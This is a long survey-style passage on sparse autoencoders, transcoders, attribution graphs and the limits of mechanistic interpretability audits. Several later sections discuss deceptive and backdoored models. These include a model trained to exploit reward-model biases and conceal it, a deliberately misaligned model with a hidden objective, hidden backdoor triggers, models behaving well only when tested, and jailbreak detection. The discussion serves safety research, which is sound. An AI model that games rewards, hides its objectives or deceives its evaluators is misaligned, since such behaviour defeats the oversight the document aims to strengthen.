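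Averages over latents can also hide worse results for the most important ones. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined over 600 SAEs and ranked latents by their average share of the total activation. They gave a language model a latent's label and asked it to order three examples by activation strength. It succeeded 61.8% of the time for the top quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 17% for guessing. The gap is small and was not significant for two of the seven types of SAE. But the top latents were also less pure in SAEs trained on artificial data with known concepts, a test that didn't rely on a language model's judgment. This fits the finding in *Sparse but Wrong* that setting k too low most harms latents for common features.

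### When nobody knows the true concepts

P depends on which concepts are on the list. If "both together" counts as a concept, the three-latent dictionary in the earlier example becomes pure, and the penalty for requiring purity disappears. Zhang and Wang likewise hold that one must fix a set of concepts at a stated level of detail before one can directly check that each latent represents a single concept.

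SAEs don't settle how finely concepts should be divided. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of a first. Many of the first SAE's latents turned out to be combinations of latents found in a smaller SAE. *A is for Absorption* describes a similar experiment, in which a latent for Einstein broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Whether that latent is polysemantic depends on whether Einstein counts as one concept or several.

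*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) proposes a score for vision models that needs no concept list. The score is based on how coherent the set of inputs that activate a latent is. This only partly avoids the question of what counts as one concept, because a latent that is active only when two concepts occur together might score well even though its direction mixes both.

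Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers who can't find such basic units should choose the size of an SAE to suit the task. The purity they require could also depend on the task. Someone studying how a model spells needs the "starts with S" latent to be active on "short", but someone who only wants to know which word the model is reading does not.

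## From reconstructing activations to explaining computation

A dictionary with one concept per latent still describes only what an activation contains. If it leaves out part of the activation, the effect of the omission depends on what later layers do with the missing part, and squared error doesn't measure that.

### Measuring error by its effect on the output

A language model's output is a probability for every possible next token. The usual measure of a change in these probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed. If a reconstruction is off by a small error e, the divergence is about

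½·eᵀGe

The matrix G measures how sensitive the output is to each direction at the current activation. Zaher and colleagues write it as G = JᵀΣJ, where J describes how the activation affects each token's score and Σ describes how the scores affect the probabilities. Small errors along a direction that J maps to zero leave the output unchanged. Zaher and colleagues point out that training on squared error doesn't use G, but they don't compute it in their experiments.

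Suppose a model with two-dimensional activations chooses between "yes" and "no", and the score for "yes" exceeds the score for "no" by 3x₁ + 0.1x₂. At an activation where both answers have a probability of 50%, two errors have these effects:

| Error | Squared error | ½·eᵀGe | Exact divergence | New probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 4 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 55% |
| (0.4, 0) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 77% |

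The first error is 25 times as large as the second by squared error, but the second changes the output more than 30 times as much. G also varies between activations. If the model assigned 99% probability to "yes", G would be about 25 times smaller, and small errors in any direction would change the output much less.

A code designed for the output should also allocate its bits differently. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent Gaussians with variances of 0.04 and 0.64, that G is roughly constant, and that two bits are available. Reverse water-filling gives both bits to x₂ if the goal is to minimise squared error, but both to x₁ if the goal is to minimise divergence. Compared with the first allocation, the second has eight times the squared error and about a twelfth of the divergence.

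Rate-distortion theory applies to any measure of distortion, so we should still expect diminishing returns per bit. A floor in squared error is less informative about the output, because the remaining error could lie in directions that don't affect the output or in the few that do.

### Running the model on reconstructions

The most direct way to test a reconstruction is to run the rest of the model on it. When Gao and colleagues did this with their 16-million-latent SAE, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, but the same SAE scored 98.2% on the metric that earlier researchers used.

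The older score compares the increase in loss caused by the reconstruction with the increase caused by setting the activation to zero. Zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. If zeroing raised the loss by 8, for example, a score of 98.2% would still mean an increase of 0.14, which can be a lot. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied a model with 67 million parameters and a loss of 2.71. An increase of 0.13 returned the loss to its level after 27% of training.

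Few researchers report the compute-based measure. Bushnaq and colleagues found only the GPT-4 figure to compare with their own results, which range from 8% to 27% when only part of the model is active on each token. Their method breaks up the weight matrices in all of the model's layers, while the GPT-4 test replaced the activations of one layer. But their model is far smaller than GPT-4, and they caution that the measure depends on how efficiently each model was trained.

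Squared error is a reasonable guide to how much an SAE damages the model's output when only the width changes. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between squared error and KL divergence for SAEs with the same k. If that relation continued to hold, a floor in squared error would imply a floor in divergence too. But the relation did not hold when they changed k after training, and TopK SAEs damaged the output less than other types with the same squared error.

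### The dispute over "pathological" errors

In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared SAE errors on GPT-2 small with random errors of the same length. The SAE errors, which he called pathological, changed the model's predictions several times as much. This suggested that SAEs were systematically missing something important to the model.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) argued that the random errors were too easy a comparison. They were equally likely to point in any direction, while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If the output depended equally on 200 of the 768 directions and not at all on the rest, a random error would have about 26% of its squared length in those 200. An error of the same length confined to them would change the output 3.8 times as much, without being unusual in any other way.

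Heimersheim and Mendel had already tried a more realistic baseline, which moved each activation towards another one drawn at random. Lee and Heimersheim found that this also removes part of the original activation, which by itself has a large effect. They instead used the difference between two other random activations as the direction of the error. With this baseline, SAE errors were generally no longer much worse than random ones. At layer 6 the two were nearly equal, but the results varied considerably between layers, and they don't explain why.

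A related experiment also suggests that reconstructions behave much like real activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved activations step by step towards a target and recorded where the output changed fastest. The fastest change came on average at step 41 for both real targets and their SAE reconstructions, and at step 52 for random targets.

The better baseline explains much of the damage that SAE errors do, but an SAE error can ruin a prediction even if it is no worse than a realistic random error.

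Researchers can also train an SAE to preserve the model's output. These end-to-end SAEs have a large squared error but a low KL divergence, which confirms that large errors in some directions can have little effect on the output. Lee and Heimersheim expected the latents of end-to-end SAEs to influence the output more than those of ordinary SAEs, but they didn't. Another risk is that an end-to-end SAE gets the right output by making the later layers compute it differently from how they normally do.

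### Imitating a layer

Explaining how a model gets from one activation to the next requires a different tool than reconstructing activations does. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. One such tool, the transcoder, predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input.

Two functions can have nearly the same values but respond very differently to small changes in their input. For example, x + 0.01·sin(100x) is always within 0.01 of x, but its slope varies between 0 and 2, while the slope of x is always 1. Depending on the input, a small change can have almost no effect or twice the right effect. Someone who uses a transcoder to predict what an intervention will do therefore needs its slopes to be right as well as its values.

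In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) checked this on Gemma 3 4B. Most of the agreement in slopes came from latents that closely matched a single MLP neuron. The other latents agreed less well and varied more between training runs. Across 13 public transcoders, the neuron-like latents made up roughly half of all latent activity in the later layers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested a simpler replacement that kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and passed the result through a trained linear map. It had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders but a much higher FVU. Adding more terms reduced the FVU without improving the KL divergence. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting what the model does.

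The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the linear map was trained partly on KL divergence, while transcoders are normally trained only on reconstruction. Transcoders were also far better at representing specific word pairs. The best latent was most active on the intended pair in 76% of cases, while the best neuron almost never was. Still, the experiment shows that FVU and KL divergence can rank two explanations of the same layer in opposite orders.

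### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders to trace how a model reaches a prediction. Their cross-layer transcoder has latents that read the activation at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all layers up to ℓ:

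ŷ_ℓ = W_(1→ℓ) a₁ + W_(2→ℓ) a₂ + … + W_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

Here a₁ holds the latent strengths at layer 1, and W_(1→ℓ) holds the directions that those latents add at layer ℓ. When the largest such transcoder, with 10 million latents, replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. The test left out prompts on which the model was wrong or more than 80% confident. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but it used prompts written for its own tasks, so the two figures aren't comparable.

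Since 50% is too low for tracing individual predictions, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement separately for each prompt. They record the error at every layer and token and add it back as a constant. They also fix the attention patterns and scaling factors at their values in the original model. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original model, and the latents affect one another linearly until they reach their activation thresholds.

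The result is an attribution graph, in which tokens, latents and outputs are nodes joined by their direct effects on each other. The added errors appear as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs, so the graph can't show what caused them. When one request to write malware was disguised with odd spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes.

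Two scores measure how much of a graph the latents account for. The replacement score is the share of influence from input tokens to the output that passes through latents and never through an error node. The completeness score is calculated from each node's direct inputs and gives partial credit, with more weight on influential nodes. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses versions of both scores that count only the latents it sorts into labelled groups.

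In a pair of example graphs, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while ordinary transcoders, one per layer, had 0.78 and 0.37. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reached about 0.95 and 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Its transcoders explained only 70% to 80% of the variance, so much of the unexplained variance seems to have little influence on the output, at least with attention held fixed.

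A full graph is too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. For one prompt, they give the completeness at four sizes:

| Nodes kept | Completeness | Gain per added node |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 | – |
| 55 | 0.70 | 0.0043 |
| 137 | 0.83 | 0.0016 |
| 236 | 0.87 | 0.0004 |

Explanations of a single prediction therefore have diminishing returns too. They also have a definite limit for any given transcoder, because keeping every node would still leave the error nodes.

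### How errors build up over layers

The two types of transcoder have nearly the same completeness but very different replacement scores. A rough calculation suggests that the difference comes from path length. In a pair of graphs for one prompt, the average path has 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary ones. If completeness is the chance that each step avoids an error node, the chance that a whole path avoids them is 0.80^2.3, or 0.60, with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78^3.7, or 0.40, with ordinary ones. The reported replacement scores are 0.61 and 0.37. The close match may be partly luck, since the path lengths and the scores come from different prompts.

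Without error nodes to correct them, the errors themselves are passed on. As a toy calculation, take a model with 20 layers in which replacing each MLP adds an error of 2% of the activations' variance:

| What later layers do to an error | Total error, as a share of variance |
|---|---|
| Shrink its square by 10% per layer | 0.18 |
| Leave it unchanged | 0.40 |
| Enlarge its square by 10% per layer | 1.15 |
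| Leave it unchanged, with all errors in the same direction | 8.0 |

The first three rows assume that errors from different layers are unrelated. All four rows have the same error per layer, but in the last two the final activation is less accurate than a constant guess. Testing an SAE or transcoder on one layer at a time therefore doesn't show which row it belongs to.

A replacement model whose errors have been corrected on one prompt can still have the wrong mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to activations in the original model and in the corrected replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew substantially over further layers. Larger dictionaries predicted the direction of the effects slightly less accurately and their size clearly less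 accurately, so widening a dictionary can reduce reconstruction error while making its predictions about interventions worse. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that holding the scaling factors fixed causes much of the error in size.

Individual connections were more reliable. One latent's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the first latent.

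Cross-layer transcoders can also produce the right output through steps the model doesn't use. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small logical network whose true computation is known. Suppose a model first computes "A and B" and then combines the result with C. A cross-layer transcoder can instead learn one latent for "A, B and C" that reads the input directly. This needs fewer active latents, so the sparsity penalty favours it, but the graph then omits the intermediate step. The paper also reports preliminary signs of similar rewriting in language models.

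The graph also doesn't explain why the model attends to particular tokens. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph traces the prediction back to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that token because "Aunt" came before it.

### Compressing a function

The coding bounds for activations don't carry over directly to computation. They assume that the receiver doesn't have the activation. Someone who has the input text and the model's weights can compute every activation exactly and needs no message at all. What an explanation of the computation has to shorten is the function f that the model computes. The natural counterpart of the rate-distortion function would be

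R_f(D) = the fewest bits that specify a function whose output differs from that of f by at most D

The difference could be the average over typical inputs or the maximum over all inputs. For a trained language model, the length of the shortest description is unknown, but the weights give an upper limit because they specify the function exactly. Even the shortest description might be unreadable or take far too long to work through.

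### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured a similar trade-off, with the length of a proof in place of the number of bits. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models pay most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. Gross and colleagues then wrote programs that prove a minimum accuracy for a given model, using this explanation to save work:

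| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test all 17 million inputs | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Test only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation to avoid testing these one by one | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without a method for tightening sums | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The second proof is about 4 million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Shortening it by another factor of 16 loses 25 points. *Evaluating Explanations* notes that the same approach can grade an explanation from any source by the guarantee it supports.

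The real accuracy is 99.9% in every row, so the table measures how loose the proofs are. It doesn't establish the best guarantee for a given length, and the last two rows show that a cleverer argument can double the guarantee at about the same length. More faithful explanations also gave tighter guarantees. The shorter proofs treat one of the model's matrices as if it had a single important direction, and they did better on models for which this was closer to true.

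Small errors with no known structure are a key obstacle to shorter proofs, because a proof has to allow for them combining in the worst possible way, as in the last row of the toy calculation. When Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices separately, the worst-case error of their product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors mostly cancel. If so, an explanation could be accurate on nearly every input and still support no useful guarantee.

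These theorems are about particular trained transformers, but the transformers are not language models. They have one attention layer and no MLPs, and they were trained on an artificial task.

### How much a network can compute in superposition

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) use a counting argument to prove a lower bound on the number of bits in a network's parameters. Suppose a network receives features that are on or off and has to compute a list of new features, each of which is on when two given input features are both on. Different lists are different functions, so each needs its own setting of the parameters. The parameters must therefore contain enough bits to distinguish all the possible lists.

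Anthropic's largest SAE has 12 million latents in use. That many input features form 72 trillion pairs, so naming one pair takes 46 bits. If each of 12 million new features is computed from one pair, almost every possible list of them takes about 550 million bits, or 69 megabytes. An explanation that specifies every connection needs at least that many bits, even if only a few features are active on any one token.

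In general, computing m features of this kind takes on the order of m·log m parameters. If each parameter has a fixed number of bits, a network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, far fewer than the exponential number that n neurons can store. Allowing errors on some inputs doesn't change these rates. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the limit.

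The theorem is about what a whole class of functions can require, so it gives no minimum length for an explanation of GPT-4 or any other trained language model. A single function in the class may have regularities that make it much shorter to describe. For example, the rule "combine each feature with the next one on the list" defines 12 million new features in one sentence. A trained language model might have many such regularities, in which case a complete explanation could be much shorter than the bound suggests.

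### Breaking up the weights

For actual language models, we have only measurements. Some of the most relevant come from parameter decomposition, which divides a model's weights into simple components and looks for the few that matter on each token. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes how the method developed. The first version split the weights into large components and kept those with the highest estimated effect. The next used simpler components and trained a second network to predict which ones are needed for each input.

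Bushnaq and colleagues extended this to a whole language model, the one with 67 million parameters. They left out the matrices that convert tokens into activations and back, and wrote each of the other 24 weight matrices as a sum of pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

On average, 205 of the about 10,000 pieces in use mattered on each token. Specifying which 205 takes about 1,440 bits, close to the 1,405 bits that an SAE needed for one activation in GPT-2. These bits only identify the pieces, so a reader still has to work out what the pieces do together. Bushnaq and colleagues say that a short description of the weights in use is only a stand-in for a short description of the computation.

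An explanation could also be a lookup table here, with a separate piece for every text that gives the right output for that text alone. Each text would need only one piece, but we would learn nothing about the model from them. To rule this out, Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay the same when any combination of the supposedly unneeded pieces is wholly or partly removed. A lookup table would fail this test, because leaving in some of the pieces made for other texts would disrupt the output.

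The requirement also determines whether explanations of two texts can be combined. They can if the pieces needed for one text don't disturb the other. The decomposition only partly meets the requirement. An automated search for the most harmful combination of pieces reached a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think full robustness is necessary, since some of these combinations would never arise in use, but they don't know how much is enough.

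They also compared their method with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. With the usual training, their method increased the loss less for the same number of active parts, under all three ways of counting them. When they trained all the methods on the same objectives, this clear lead disappeared, though their method still did better on objectives it hadn't been trained on. Part of the original advantage therefore came from training on the model's output, as with end-to-end SAEs.

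### Training models that are easier to explain

Another option is to train a model whose computation has a short description from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they removed as much of the model as possible while keeping the loss on that task low. The remaining circuit had about a sixteenth as many connections as a circuit found the same way in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

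One task was to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. Its circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. Replacing everything outside the circuits with average values preserved performance on the tasks, but removing the circuits severely harmed it.

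Another circuit determines how many brackets a model closes by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. The average weakens as a list gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would make mistakes on new inputs with long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes.

Sparser weights made the circuits smaller but the models less capable. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the models more capable. This adds little to the description length, for the same reason that widening a dictionary at fixed k adds little. If the model has N possible weights and L of them are nonzero, specifying which ones takes about L·log₂ N bits, so doubling N adds only one bit per nonzero weight.

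Later work supports the claim that the parts are readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. The main obstacle is scale. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), it is still difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and training weight-sparse models takes much more compute than ordinary training. The 16-fold saving also comes from simple, hand-picked tasks, so it is weak evidence of how large a circuit for a complicated behaviour would be.

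To explain an existing model this way, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues train a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. Each bridge is in effect an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so the translation has its own reconstruction error. The group's results so far are preliminary.

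## What an audit can conclude when part of the model is unexplained

A mechanistic audit checks a model's safety by inspecting its internal computation as well as its behaviour. Every current method leaves part of that computation unexplained. How much this matters depends on what the auditor is trying to establish.

### Complete lists and weaker goals

The most ambitious goal is enumerative safety, in which researchers would check every item in a complete list of a model's features and so learn something about all its possible behaviour. People would like to know that a model will never lie or manipulate anyone. Ordinary testing can't establish this, because it measures average performance on a sample, while "never" includes inputs that nobody has tried. The idea goes back to a sketch by Elhage and colleagues. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, describes it as a "north star" for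 Anthropic's interpretability research, but also calls it vague and highly speculative.

The argument fails if the list of features is incomplete or if danger comes from combinations of them. "Customer's password" and "send an email" are both ordinary features that are alarming only together. Checking every pair is impractical because a large dictionary contains trillions of them. Olah hopes that features come in families, so that people can understand a huge list the way they understand a well-organised database. *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* objects that the strategy relies on a strong hypothesis about features that is probably false.

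Other goals require less, and unexplained error affects them differently:

| Goal | Effect of unexplained error |
|---|---|
| List every feature and rule out danger | One dangerous omission makes the conclusion false |
| Find a named mechanism, such as one for deception | A discovery still counts, but a failed search is weak evidence |
| Explain one behaviour | Matters only if the missing part influences that behaviour |
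| Flag inputs that the dictionary explains badly | The error is the signal |

### Why average error is the wrong certificate

Suppose a feature is active on one token in 10 million and accounts for 5% of the activation's squared length there. If that activation is of typical size, missing the feature raises an SAE's FVU by 0.05 × 10⁻⁷, or 5 × 10⁻⁹. An FVU of 0.2 is therefore consistent with missing up to 40 million such features, and an FVU of 0.001 with missing up to 200,000. The FVU would have to be below 5 × 10⁻⁹ to rule out even one.

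Many language models store numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, whose rounding error is about 2 × 10⁻⁶ of the variance, over 400 times as much as the missing feature adds. Yet rounding would leave the feature plainly visible on the token where it is active. Rounding error is spread over all tokens, while the missing feature's error is concentrated on a few, and the average error doesn't reflect this difference.

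Measuring the effect on the model's output doesn't solve this. Even if leaving out the feature caused a KL divergence of 10 on its token, an enormous change, the average divergence would rise by only one millionth.

Average error can also make an explanation look worse than it is, because some of the error may lie in directions that no later layer uses. And simulations by Korznikov and colleagues showed that an explanation can have fairly low error even when its latents are wrong.

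The gain from the last latent is more informative than the total error. According to the fitted GPT-4 law at k = 32, adding one latent to a dictionary of about 4 million lowers the FVU by 5 × 10⁻⁹. A wider SAE that always learned the most valuable features first should therefore have found a feature that lowers the FVU by that much. A feature ten times as rare would need about 30 million latents, and each further factor of ten multiplies the required width by about seven. This estimate is optimistic because SAEs don't learn features strictly in that order, as the London boroughs missing from Anthropic's largest SAE suggest.

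The auditor also needs to see the feature when it is active. A random sample of 1 million tokens has a 90% chance of not containing it. For a 95% chance of at least one occurrence, the auditor needs a sample of 30 million tokens. If the feature responds only to a secret trigger that never appears in ordinary text, sampling ordinary text will not reveal it, however large the sample.

### Errors on single tokens

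Missing the feature raises the error on the token where it is active from about 0.20 to 0.25, which an auditor could notice. If the errors on ordinary tokens follow a bell curve centered on 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, flagging every token with an error above 0.25 catches the feature half the time, but it also flags about 1.6 million of every 10 million ordinary tokens.

The auditor can do much better by first predicting each token's error with a linear probe, as Engels and colleagues did. If the probe explains 90% of the variance, the standard deviation of the rest is 0.016. Flagging tokens whose error exceeds the prediction by 0.05 still catches the feature half the time, and false alarms fall to about 8,000. Real errors probably have more extreme values than a bell curve, so the true number would be higher, but another language model could still review a list of that length.

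High error can coincide with inputs that matter for safety. In the disguised malware request that Ameisen and colleagues traced, the words that the latents failed to explain were the disguised ones. But odd spelling and rare languages may also produce high error, so it is only a reason to examine an input more closely.

### What follows from each cause of the error

If the remaining error were noise that the model never uses, an auditor could ignore it and the audit would still be complete. An auditor can test this by removing the error and checking whether the output changes. Experiments by Engels and colleagues suggest that the model does use much of what SAEs leave out. Measuring distortion by its effect on the output would at least separate the error that the model uses from the error that it doesn't.

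Rare features are a much bigger problem for a full audit, because the missing features could be the dangerous ones. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Bricken and colleagues in which AI agents had to discover the hidden objective of a deliberately misaligned model. The model had learned about the objective from made-up documents. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included those documents and failed with one trained without them. Training SAEs on text about the dangers that concern auditors should therefore help, much as medical text helped the medical SAEs. But auditors would have to know which dangers to look for, which turns the full audit into a search for named mechanisms.

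When a feature is curved, the dictionary may split it across several latents, none of which represents it alone. For example, one latent might be active when the model is fairly sure that it is being tested and another when it is certain. Someone who reads the labels one by one could miss that both belong to one scale, or misjudge values between them. A complete list of features is still possible in principle, but each item should be a whole shape. Dictionaries that group directions into blocks are a step towards this.

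A tight limit on k affects explanations of single tokens most directly. The dictionary may include every feature, but the explanation of a token leaves out a weak feature when k stronger ones are active. An auditor looking for a known latent can compute its score anyway, or encode the suspicious token again with a larger k. Neither helps if the SAE was trained with too small a k, because its latents then mix concepts and their labels may be wrong. Fixing that requires retraining the SAE with a larger k.

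The real error probably includes some of each, in unknown proportions. Until someone can separate them, an auditor has to allow for the possibility that rare features are missing.

### The dispute over full understanding

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) makes the best-known case for the ambitious approach. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that behaviour is poor evidence about deception, since a deceptive model would behave well when tested. He wants a "brain scan" with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to lie or seek power. He would bet on having one within five to ten years, and Anthropic aims for interpretability to reliably detect "most" problems by 2027. Detecting most problems is a weaker standard than enumerative safety, because a scan could meet it without a complete list of the model's features.

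Dario Amodei's "The Urgency of Interpretability" says that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may have a billion or more. That would put the share of features found at about 3%. Most of the latents in that sparse autoencoder were dead, however, so the share is closer to 1%, if latents can be counted as features at all.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind accepts the criticism of behavioural tests but thinks interpretability has problems just as deep. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), written in a personal capacity, he asks whether ruling out deception would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model. He says models have some clean structure and a long tail of messy special cases. He guesses that deception would be in the clean part, but he can't be sure. He is more hopeful about using interpretability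 to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it isn't.

One recommendation is to combine imperfect checks that fail for different reasons. Two checks that each miss 20% of problems will together miss only 4% if their failures are independent, but the second adds nothing if both miss the same problems. An internal check can therefore be worth adding to a behavioural one even if it is less accurate.

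One commenter on Nanda's post suggested running only the part of the model that people understand, so that nothing hidden in the rest can affect the output. The unexplained error would then make the model less capable rather than less safe. So far the loss of capability is large, since using SAE reconstructions at even one layer of GPT-4 badly damaged its predictions. Another commenter objected that existing explanations account for more like 20% to 50% of the small parts they address. Another worry in the discussion was that a reconstruction could carry unexplained information in the exact strengths of its latents. On/off latents would prevent this but increase the error.

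Google DeepMind's interpretability team became more sceptical of SAEs after testing them on a practical task. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests, including ones hidden by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), and tested the detectors on jailbreaks that were not in the training data. A linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect. Probes on about 20 SAE latents fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks, and training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

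A linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction was also significantly worse than one on the original activation, so the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent that an auditor would want. The experiment used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear error at this layer of the base version, among others, hardly changed with SAE width. Nobody has shown that the lost information is in the nonlinear error, but it would be worth checking.

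*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that simple methods matched SAEs even on tasks where SAEs had looked promising, such as spotting low-quality data. The accompanying post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, suggests that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is.

Smith and colleagues stopped giving priority to basic SAE research, though they still found SAEs useful for exploring unexpected behaviour and debugging datasets. In December 2025, the team went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, giving up the goal of reverse-engineering whole models and choosing to judge methods by their results on concrete tasks. One of its reasons is that the error of learned dictionaries "shows no signs of going away". But the team also notes that larger SAEs capture concepts that were previously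 in the error, so the error is shrinking, if slowly. The team's other objection, that nobody knows what a lower but nonzero error allows people to do, is harder to answer.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that a useful short explanation of a leading model exists. The model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte. They argue that if such a paragraph captured the model's behaviour, the model could probably be much smaller. This is a good objection to summarising a whole model, but a question about a model can have a short answer even when the model has no short description, just as the question of whether a program ever deletes files has a yes-or-no answer however long the program is.

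They also argue that compression keeps general patterns and loses unusual cases, which is often where the risks are. This agrees with the rare-feature calculation. They recommend a top-down approach in which researchers directly detect and change patterns of activity across many neurons. This doesn't require a dictionary, but a detector for a chosen property can't reveal a danger that nobody has thought of.

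The pragmatic turn has drawn criticism. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that curiosity drives most important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have planned theirs around a foreseeable payoff. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) warns that if interpretability has to beat methods that never look inside a model, only work that wins that comparison will survive, whether or not it improves understanding. Nanda hasn't been persuaded and thinks the most ambitious vision is probably dead, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

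### Describing activations in words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use no fixed dictionary. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into a description of up to about 500 tokens, and the reconstructor turns that description back into an activation. Both first learn from text summaries. The verbaliser then gets a higher reward for descriptions that allow a more accurate reconstruction.

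An NLA is still a form of lossy compression, with the description as the message and the two models as a very large shared codebook. The trained NLAs leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, and the variance they explain grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so further training has diminishing returns too. If prose carries about 3 bits per token for a reader who predicts it well, 500 tokens hold about 1,500 bits, close to the 1,405 bits of the SAE in the GPT-2 example. Only some of those bits describe the activation, because the verbaliser's wording is partly random.

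Here too, the FVU is a poor measure of usefulness. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a higher FVU than those for two smaller Claude models but did best on four of five tests of what the descriptions reveal. The comparison is only suggestive because the models also differ in other ways.

Words have a clear advantage over a dictionary because they can name something that has no latent of its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit 47 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It had read about the biases in fake research documents and had also learned to hide what it was doing. AI agents with an NLA could discover the cause of this behavior without the training data. SAEs did not reliably help, because they revealed individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not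 the idea that connected them.

The NLA's training text didn't include the fake documents either, but the verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, which had already learned their content. NLAs can therefore avoid part of the rare-feature problem by using what the model has learned. However, the NLAs did not help the agents find significantly more of the individual biases, and explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models.

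A description may omit a rare feature, because training still minimises an average error. Leaving out the feature from the earlier calculation would again raise that average by only 5 × 10⁻⁹. A model may also contain information that it can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden backdoor, which might be unable to name the trigger even though other methods that examine its internals can detect it.

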